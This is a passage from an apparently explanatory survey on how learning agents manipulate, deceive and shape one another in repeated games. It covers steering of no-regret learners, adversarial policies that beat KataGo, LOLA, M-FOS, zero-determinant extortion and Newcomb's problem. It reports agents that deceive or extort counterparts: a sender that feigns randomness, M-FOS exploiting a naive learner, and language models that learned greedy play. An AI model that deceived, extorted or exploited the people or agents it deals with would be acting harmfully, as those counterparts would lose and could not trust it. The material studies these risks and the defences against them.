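An optimiser can sometimes do even better by changing its behaviour partway through. The learners at risk are mean-based, meaning they almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Exponential weights and many other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

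Deng and colleagues demonstrate this with the following game, in which the optimiser chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. The optimiser's payoff comes first. The 0.1 stands in for a small positive number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, because that gives the optimiser a payoff of 2. It can't get this payoff by committing to a fixed strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimiser −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's three actions gives the optimiser more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

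Suppose the players meet for 1,000 rounds and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the learner always plays the action with the highest total. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Keeps playing Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Switches to Right |
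| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

The optimiser earns nothing for 550 rounds and then 2 a round for 450 rounds, an average of 0.9. As the 0.1 shrinks, the average approaches 1. Mid is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but its total is so low after the first half that it doesn't catch up until the last round. A learner using exponential weights switches more gradually, but in a long enough game the optimiser earns almost the same.

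The learner earns a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret. An agent that monitored only its regret would find nothing wrong.

Deng and colleagues described the learner's running totals as a position that the optimiser steers from round to round, and left a general method for finding the optimiser's best plan as an open problem. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller in repeated auctions extracts the full surplus from a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm, leaving the buyer with almost no gain from trading.

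### Swap regret

Swap regret is a stricter measure that does detect this manipulation. For each action, it measures how much more the best replacement would have earned in the rounds where the learner played that action. It adds up these gains and divides by n. In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and the optimiser played Bottom in all of them. Replacing Right with Mid would have earned 1 more each time, so the average swap regret is 450/1,000, or 0.45.

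Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. For any action b that the learner plays often, the optimiser's moves in the rounds where the learner plays b form a mixture. b must be close to a best response to that mixture, or the learner would have swap regret. The optimiser therefore earns little more in those rounds than it could have earned by committing to the mixture, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

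In the example, a learner with low swap regret would soon detect that Mid beats Right in the rounds since the learner switched to Right, and the earlier rounds of Top would not count against Mid.

Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour for building such a learner, which runs a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for action a weights each round by the probability that the agent played a, and learns what the agent should have played instead. The agent then finds a set of probabilities that the copies leave unchanged. If it picks a copy at random with those probabilities and plays the action that copy outputs, it plays each action with the same probability as it picks that action's copy.

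### What this protection costs

The bound on average swap regret is 2√(k ln k / n), so the agent needs k times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee.

| Actions | Bound on regret after 10,000 rounds | Bound on swap regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

A learner with only two actions avoids this cost, because Deng and colleagues show that low regret then implies low swap regret.

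An optimiser can gain a lot by manipulating a learner even when the learner's swap regret is small. In an example from Hartline, the learner earns only 0.01 more from Right than from Left when the optimiser plays Up, while the optimiser earns 1 from Up and Left and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with an average swap regret of 0.005 might play Left half the time against Up, which would give the optimiser 0.5 a round. The optimiser eventually loses this advantage, but a learner may take a very long time to choose correctly when its payoffs differ so little.

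The agent may also earn less than it could. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found that when two agents both minimise swap regret, at least one could earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy in almost every game where every equilibrium requires at least one player to randomise. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception because committing to a strategy gains a player nothing. In some games, an agent facing a learner with low swap regret does at least as well by minimising ordinary regret.

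Hartline notes that learners need stronger guarantees than low swap regret in games with private information and in games with several moves per round, both of which are common in negotiation. Low swap regret also does no more than stop the optimiser from exceeding its Stackelberg value, so in chicken the learner still ends up swerving.

### When the optimiser doesn't know the learner's payoffs

In all these examples the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an optimiser that has to learn them during play. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimiser's average payoff below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount in one of the two games. A learner that accepts a little regret can therefore conceal its payoffs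 well enough to avoid being steered.

The optimiser can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates its strategy. Suppose each player has two actions, and after every round the learner shifts towards whichever action was better against the optimiser's last strategy. The direction of the shift shows the optimiser which action the learner prefers. The optimiser can use this to search for the mixture of its own two actions that makes the learner indifferent, starting with an even mixture and repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer. Ten steps locate the mixture to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The optimiser then commits to a mixture slightly to the side that produces the reply it wants, because a small error in the other direction could produce the wrong reply. In a second case, the optimiser knows the learner's exact update formula and step sizes,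 and infers the learner's payoffs from how far the learner's probabilities move. Both cases assume that the optimiser sees these probabilities, but a real counterpart would often see only the learner's moves.

A counterpart can sometimes work out quickly how best to play against a learner that resists manipulation. Brown and colleagues give a game in which an optimiser can find its Stackelberg strategy fairly quickly against any learner with low swap regret. In the same game, the number of rounds it needs against a mean-based learner grows exponentially with the number of actions.

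Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, study how a learner should choose its learning algorithm when it doesn't know its opponent's payoffs but has a probability for each possibility. The opponent knows the chosen algorithm and responds with whatever sequence of moves earns it the most. They show how to compute the learner's best no-regret algorithm efficiently. In effect, this algorithm offers each possible opponent a long-run pattern of play, and switches to minimising swap regret if the opponent departs from it. They also report that in some games, standard algorithms such as exponential weights are dominated, meaning that another algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some. An agent can therefore gain by using what it knows about its counterpart's incentives to choose how it learns.

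### Exploiting simple habits

Many players follow much simpler rules than these, and *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) shows that an exploiter can beat them with very little information. The exploiter plays a symmetric game of wins, ties and losses without knowing which actions beat which or seeing who won each round. It sees only its opponent's moves, but it knows which rule the opponent follows.

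One such habit is win-stay, lose-shift. In this version, the opponent repeats a move after a win and shifts to the next move in a fixed order after a loss or a tie. The exploiter first learns the whole order by varying its moves to make the opponent shift. It then keeps playing one move until the opponent plays the same move twice in a row. The opponent repeats a move only after winning, so the repeated move must beat the exploiter's. Once the exploiter has learned what beats each move, it can win a round, predict which move the opponent will shift to, and play the move that beats it. It can do this every round.

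| Opponent's habit | Most rounds the exploiter can fail to win, with three actions |
|---|---|
| Plays whatever beats the exploiter's last move | 4 |
| Plays whatever beats the exploiter's least-used move | 8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 13 |

The exploiter can also beat follow-the-leader, but the number of rounds it fails to win can keep growing slowly as the match gets longer.

Prediction alone is not enough to win these games. Blum and Dutz describe a game with six actions in which the exploiter is slightly wrong about which actions beat which. It predicts every move correctly and expects to win each round, but it ties one round in three and loses the other two. This continues forever because nothing the exploiter sees contradicts its mistake.

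Their guarantees apply only to opponents that follow a habit exactly. In experiments, people playing rock-paper-scissors tend to follow something like win-stay, lose-shift, but not consistently. An exploiter could still profit from this, but it would not win nearly every round. Against an opponent that randomises to minimise regret, the exploiter would get only about the value of the game.

### Deceiving a shallower reasoner

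An agent that models its counterpart's reasoning to a fixed depth is vulnerable to one that reasons a level deeper. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers after refusals, but one insists on keeping at least 10% of the money and the other at least 50%. Refusing low offers is worthwhile only against these last two types, so the receiver accepts any offer from a sender it believes to be random.

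A sender that can simulate the receiver can exploit the way it learns. The sender opens with a generous offer that the two bargaining types would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the low offers never count as evidence that the sender isn't random, and the receiver keeps accepting.

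The receiver can't represent this deeper reasoner, but it can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues add two checks to the receiver's Bayesian updating.

1. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type and compresses them with gzip, a standard file-compression program. It rejects a type if the real offers compress unusually well or badly by comparison, as a long run of identical low offers would.

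2. It compares its total earnings with the earnings it would expect from each type, and rejects types that don't fit.

If no type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every later offer. These refusals hurt both players, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee them. Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows exactly how the checks work. In their simulations, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's earnings plausible. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

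The receiver did not always gain. Against the sender willing to keep as little as 10%, the best settings raised the receiver's average payoff from 0.1 to about 0.2 a round. Against the sender that insisted on half, most settings soon triggered the alarm and left the receiver with less than 0.1, although the sender also lost a lot.

False alarms were also common. Even the most lenient settings reduced the receiver's average payoff with a genuinely random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4, and the strictest almost always ended in a false alarm. No single setting was best against all the senders, and the receiver doesn't know in advance which one it faces.

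### Adversarial opponents in Go

A counterpart can exploit an agent even after the agent has stopped learning, because the counterpart can still learn from it. The best-known example involves KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by self-play that was already much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary then won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

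The adversary was a poor Go player by ordinary standards. Its most effective attack led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounded. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and a human expert learned to carry it out without a computer's help. KataGo had trained by playing against itself, and those games rarely produced such positions.

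Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained programs on hand-made examples of the attack, trained them against a series of new adversaries, and replaced the usual neural network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

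## What happens when agents try to influence how others learn?

A company that buys chairs from the same seller every month may have a reason to refuse an acceptable offer. If the seller's software learns from each deal, a refusal this month may teach it to concede sooner next month. Refusing for this reason is a form of opponent shaping. Much of the research on opponent shaping began with the problem that ordinary learners, which don't try to shape each other, usually end up defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

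### Why independent learners defect

Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation then earns each player 1 a round and mutual defection earns 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out when a selfish learner gains by cooperating more. They define a partner's reciprocity as its chance of cooperating after the learner cooperates, minus its chance of cooperating after the learner defects. One more cooperative move costs the learner 1 and brings back, on average, 2 times the partner's reciprocity. Cooperating more therefore pays only if

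reciprocity > cost / benefit

which is 1/2 in this game. A partner that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% after defection has a reciprocity of 0.8, so each extra cooperative move returns 1.6. If the two figures are 60% and 40%, it returns only 0.4.

Learners usually start with random strategies, and a partner whose two probabilities are random passes the threshold only one time in eight. Most learners therefore find that cooperating lowers their reward, so they do it less. Each learner also treats its partner's strategy as fixed, so it doesn't account for the main benefit of reciprocating, which is giving the partner a reason to cooperate.

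Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) call such agents naive learners in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Their version of the same game subtracts 2 from every payoff, so mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, after the title of their paper. Let θ1 and θ2 be the parameters that define the two agents' policies, and let V1 and V2 be the agents' expected returns. A naive learner changes θ1 in whatever direction raises V1(θ1, θ2) fastest. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise its return after the counterpart's next learning step:

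V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 = η × ∂V2/∂θ2

Δθ2 is the step a naive counterpart would take, and η is that counterpart's learning rate. For small steps, the expression is approximately V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 × ∂V1/∂θ2. Differentiating this with respect to θ1, while treating ∂V1/∂θ2 as fixed, gives the LOLA update:

change in θ1 = δ × [∂V1/∂θ1 + η × (∂V1/∂θ2) × (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)]

Here δ is the agent's own learning rate. The first term in the brackets is what a naive learner would use. The second multiplies how much the agent gains when the counterpart's policy changes by how strongly the agent's own policy affects the direction of the counterpart's learning. (With many parameters, these become products of vectors and matrices.)

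For example, suppose the counterpart cooperates 40% of the time whatever happens, and the agent's own reciprocity is 0.2. If the agent becomes more reciprocal, it cooperates more often without any immediate return, so the naive term is −0.4. But the agent gains 1.8 per unit increase in the counterpart's cooperation, and each unit of reciprocity raises the counterpart's incentive to cooperate by 2. With η = 0.5, the shaping term is 0.5 × 1.8 × 2 = 1.8. The two terms sum to 1.4, so a LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal, whereas a naive learner would become less reciprocal. Once the agent's reciprocity passes 1/2, the counterpart begins learning to cooperate.

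In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a score of −1.06 per round and usually learned something like tit-for-tat. The table is from a separate comparison and shows an agent's score for each combination of learning rules.

| | Naive counterpart | LOLA counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever rule its counterpart uses. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes that the counterpart uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it scored −1.17, worse than ordinary LOLA's −1.04. They took this as a sign that agents would not keep moving to higher-order versions to out-anticipate each other, though they left open whether a broader search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

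The basic method also requires the counterpart's payoffs and policy parameters, which a real negotiator would rarely have. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the parameters from behaviour in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate them.

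### When both agents use LOLA

A LOLA agent assumes that its counterpart is a naive learner, which is false when the counterpart also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly attributes LOLA's failures to agents that proceed because they expect the other to adjust. LOLA treats ∂V1/∂θ2 as fixed, and the paper finds that the dependence this ignores is important for stable learning.

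Trying to influence how another agent learns can backfire when both agents do it, as in the game of chicken. In a version where each driver gets −100 for a crash, a LOLA agent tends to go straight after its first update, to teach the other driver to swerve. This works against most learners, but two LOLA agents both go straight, and they averaged −85.96 against each other.

An agent could instead assume that its counterpart will make a LOLA update rather than a naive one, but this assumption would also be false if the counterpart did the same. Each further level of anticipation also requires a higher derivative, which is harder to estimate.

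### Treating learning as one long game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), the source of the chicken experiment, describes a method called M-FOS that avoids these derivatives. M-FOS treats the counterpart's whole learning process as one long game, in which each turn is a complete repeated game. At each turn the shaper chooses a policy, plays it and collects the total payoff, and the counterpart then learns from the result. After 100 turns, a training algorithm adjusts the shaper to increase its total payoff across all of them. The shaper can therefore learn to accept losses in early turns if they lead the counterpart to behave in ways that earn the shaper more later. It doesn't need to know the counterpart's learning rule.

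The table shows the results for the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation again scores −1 and mutual defection −2.

| Counterpart | M-FOS agent's score | Counterpart's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than it would have under permanent mutual defection. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to keep the learner cooperating. Because the learner changed its policy only a little each turn, it went on cooperating for a while after cooperation had stopped benefiting it. An optimiser that builds up a misleading history against a regret minimiser exploits a similar delay.

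The result against LOLA undermines the hope that no agent could profit by anticipating better than LOLA does. But Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better result. Only the genetic algorithm found the exploit, while the version trained by reinforcement learning ended up close to mutual cooperation with LOLA, with scores of −1.03 and −1.02.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated after each had trained first with only naive learners, then gradually with more M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes how M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners, and learns reciprocity when two M-FOS agents train together.

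### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large neural networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derive a much cheaper rule. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t, A1(t), with

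A1(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier times k of γ^(t−k) × A1(k)] × A2(t)

A2(t) is the counterpart's advantage, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and β controls the strength of shaping. The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent recently. The table shows how the added term changes the probability of an action.

| | Action helps the counterpart | Action hurts the counterpart |
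|---|---|---|
| Recent results better than average | More likely | Less likely |
| Recent results worse than average | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose an action leaves the agent worse off by 0.5 and the counterpart better off by 1, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the bracketed sum is 2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, so the agent learns to take the action. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, so the agent learns to avoid it.

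The derivation assumes that the counterpart tries to maximise its own return and chooses actions by the exponential formula of the quantal response model. Duque and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the LOLA update has a similar form, with products of the two agents' advantages. They also prove that the added term is zero whenever the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium. This keeps cooperation stable once agents reach it, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term does not move agents away from it.

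In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models. They first trained several open-source models with standard reinforcement learning in three two-player games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the other two, the players divided items, in one case after exchanging messages. The models started out fairly cooperative but learned to play greedily in all three games. Some of the greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a more capable model from OpenAI, because it was too cooperative.

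Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners. Piche and colleagues then froze one of these models and trained a new learner against it. The learner could not exploit it and moved towards cooperation. Training requires the other agent's rewards, which a company would not normally know for a rival's agent, but the finished model can run without them.

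### Extortion

Shaping doesn't have to lead to a fair result. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of simple strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, that force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores. An extortionate strategy uses this to claim a larger share of whatever the players earn above mutual defection. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extorter that claims three times its partner's share enforces

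(extorter's score − 1) = 3 × (partner's score − 1)

It does this by adjusting how often it cooperates. After each round, it subtracts 1 from each player's payoff to get that player's surplus, then subtracts three times its partner's surplus from its own. It divides the result by 26, and adds 1 if it cooperated in that round. The total is its probability of cooperating in the next round.

| Last round | Extorter's payoff | Partner's payoff | Own surplus − 3 × partner's | Chance extorter cooperates next |
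|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extorter's frequency of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so its changes must average zero over a long game. The quantity in the fourth column must then average zero too, which produces the relationship the extorter wants. This holds whatever the partner does, even if the partner remembers more of the game.

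The partner can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's score three times as much. Its best response is to cooperate every time. The extorter then defects in 4/11 of rounds and earns about 3.73 a round, while the partner earns about 1.91. Each would get 3 a round from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. An extorter that demands a larger share can get closer to 13/3 a round, but the partner's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero. If the extorter demands only an equal share, one version of the strategy is tit-for-tat.

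In Press and Dyson's simulations, a partner that kept making small improvements to its own score always ended up giving the extorter its maximum score. They argue that a partner that knows it is facing an extorter is in an ultimatum game. It can accept the unfair split, or it can refuse to cooperate, hoping the extorter will lower its demand, though refusing hurts both players. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing won't lower the demand.

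M-FOS learned a close approximation of this strategy without being given it. Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with a learner that played a best response to each policy M-FOS chose. M-FOS scored −0.71, better than mutual cooperation, and the two agents' payoffs fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts this as a spontaneous rediscovery within about a decade of Press and Dyson's paper.

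### Cooperation through mutual extortion

If two extorters with fixed strategies each demand three times the other's surplus, both demands can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so each player earns the same as under mutual defection. Extorters that are still learning can reach a different outcome. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learners can learn to extort each other and end up cooperating, without any built-in shaping rule.

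Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the other got −1. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

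Weis and colleagues tested two training algorithms, one of which was a standard method called advantage actor-critic. The other trains a neural network to predict the game's actions and rewards, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and shifts the network's predicted actions towards those that do well in the simulations. The formula for this shift has the same form as Cicero's planning rule. Across ten random seeds, agents trained with either algorithm converged to cooperation with other learners.

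They then separated the process into steps.

1. **Learning to adapt within a game.** Agents trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent from its early moves and play a best response for the rest of the game. The network's parameters don't change during the game. It adapts by using the history of play as input, which researchers call in-context learning.

2. **Learning to extort.** Weis and colleagues froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to play so that the adaptive agent's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms. It earned about 0.9 a round with the prediction-based algorithm and 1.25 with actor-critic.

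3. **Extorting each other.** When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game. Training then reinforced this change, and they moved towards mutual cooperation.

The full experiment combines these effects. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptive, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and the learners' pressure on each other leads to cooperation.

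Two changes to the set-up led to mutual defection instead. In the first, the agents trained only against another learner, so they had no varied opponents to adapt to. In the second, they kept the mixed opponents but received each fixed opponent's strategy at the start of the game, or a signal that the opponent was another learner. They no longer had to infer anything from its moves, which removed the adaptability that made them open to influence. (Knowing that a counterpart runs the same software can support cooperation by a different route, through what an agent's own choice reveals about the other's.)

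The third step was also less reliable than the overall result. Extorters trained with actor-critic moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection.

### Do these results carry over to larger settings?

Weis and colleagues suggest that cooperation could emerge in a similar way among large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data, but their experiments used small networks, two players and one game. Piche and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning made language models greedy, which seems to be evidence against this suggestion. But their models trained against versions of themselves, and Weis and colleagues' agents also defected when they trained without varied opponents. To test the suggestion, researchers could train language models against a wide mix of partners without revealing who the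 partners are. Commercial agents that announce which company or model they represent might be closer to the version of Weis and colleagues' experiment with known identities.

Some evidence for shaping comes from larger groups. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that overharvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploitative baseline scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative method. The copied agent was the best of ten that were trained, so a typical one may do worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the general formula for larger groups. It adds up the other agents' advantages, each weighted by the trained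 agent's own past results.

Cooperation can emerge in a large group without any agent trying to shape how others learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners that each adjusted to the whole population and never anticipated anyone's learning. When all of them learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied widely, they settled on a form of generous tit-for-tat that always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both populations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. Where rates varied, the slow learners were still highly reciprocal at that point, so the others did better by cooperating with them and learned to do so.

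Shaping can't work on a counterpart that doesn't learn. In the LOLA update, the shaping term is multiplied by the counterpart's learning rate, so it should be zero for a fixed opponent. An agent that wrongly assumes a positive rate will keep giving up reward to influence learning that isn't happening. Advantage Alignment agents in the Coin Game were not exploited by an opponent that always defected, but they couldn't make it cooperate either.

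A learning agent can also refuse to give in to an extorter. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can promote fairness and cooperation. If the extorter is also trying to raise its score, an agent that cooperates only on fair terms gives it a reason to demand less. Each side then does better if the other adapts, and they may not know which of them will change first.

### Is shaping a form of manipulation?

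*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to "manipulate" another player's learning. The paper uses the word technically, but critics can take it literally when the counterpart is a person or a much weaker agent. M-FOS built up a naive learner's cooperation and then exploited it, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did with human investors. Press and Dyson point out that a player who can set another's score could reward any feature of the other's last thousand moves, and so train it to behave in almost any way. Weis and colleagues' agents also defected heavily against fixed opponents that didn't respond like tit-for-tat, so their cooperation did not extend to partners that couldn't retaliate.

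One reply is that every incentive shapes behaviour. A tit-for-tat player teaches its partner to cooperate, and a shop that gives loyalty discounts teaches customers to return. The weaker party may also benefit. A naive learner scored −1.54 with a LOLA agent and −1.99 with another naive learner, although the LOLA agent gained more. But this defence would also excuse extortion, because an extorted partner that earns 1.91 is better off than under mutual defection, even though it would earn 3 under fair cooperation. The disagreement is therefore largely about which alternative to use as the comparison.

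The earlier disclosure test is whether influence would still work if its target knew about it. This rules out deception such as M-FOS's treatment of the naive learner, which depended on the learner failing to foresee each switch to defection. Extortion passes the test despite its unfair terms, because an extorter could publish its four probabilities and its partner's best response would still be to cooperate every time.

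Designers can also give a shaper a fairer goal, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with their equal-earnings adversary. However, a company that earns more from an exploitative agent has a reason to deploy one, and its customers may have little power to push back. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played long games against computer programs. When they knew they were facing a program, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one. After some learning, people cooperated about equally often with both strategies, and more than half of the extorters averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

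## What should an agent do when its own choice is evidence about another's?

Suppose two shops sell the same chair and use pricing agents built on the same model with the same instructions. Each agent must decide overnight whether to hold its price or undercut the other. Neither choice can affect the other, and neither agent can retaliate. But if one agent decides to undercut, the other has probably decided the same, because it went through the same reasoning. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether an agent should consider this kind of evidence when it chooses.

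### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The argument began with a puzzle that William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

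In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against a copy of itself without communicating. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction.

### Causal and evidential expected payoffs

An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its action would cause. One that follows evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the difference with the do-notation of causal inference. In simplified form, the causal value of action a is

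sum over outcomes o of P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

and its evidential value is

sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × u(o)

P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability. do(a) means that the agent takes action a regardless of what would normally prompt it, so the action is evidence only about what it causes.

In Newcomb's problem, let r be the predictor's accuracy. The evidential value of taking one box is r × $1,000,000, and that of taking both is (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. With r = 0.99, these are $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever r is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

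For the causal calculation, let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both whatever q is and however accurate the predictor is.

The table gives the same calculations for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
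|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, if the other acts alike with probability p | 3p | 5 − 4p | Cooperate if p is above 5/7 |
| Causal, if the other cooperates with probability q | 3q | 1 + 4q | Defect for every q |

Two copies that reason evidentially therefore earn 3 each, while two that reason causally earn 1 each.

### The dominance argument

The main argument for taking both boxes has three premises.

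1. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice can't change which.
2. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing.
3. If one action is better in every possible state of the world, and the choice doesn't affect which state is the real one, the agent should take that action.

Evidential theorists reject the third premise. Both sides agree that dominance arguments need some restriction. Without one, a student could argue that she will either pass or fail, that in either case she would rather not have revised, and that she therefore shouldn't revise. Causal theorists block this argument by requiring that the choice have no effect on the state. Evidential theorists also require that the choice provide no evidence about the state, and in Newcomb's problem it provides very strong evidence.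 We can't use the dominance argument to decide which restriction is right, because it already relies on the causal one.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box usually appeal to results. Everyone knows in advance that agents that take one box almost always leave with a million dollars, and that agents that take both almost never do. If the aim is money, the way of choosing that predictably brings in far more of it seems better.

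Causal theorists reply that the comparison is unfair because the two groups faced different boxes. Whether the box is full or empty, agents that take both leave with $1,000 more than agents that face the same contents and take only one. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, and a rational agent isn't at fault for being offered less.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that someone could design a problem to reward a bad rule. For example, a predictor might pay only agents that always pick the first option in alphabetical order. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. A causal theorist can grant all this and still say that once the boxes are on the table, leaving the $1,000 gains the agent nothing.

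### When the correlation has a common cause

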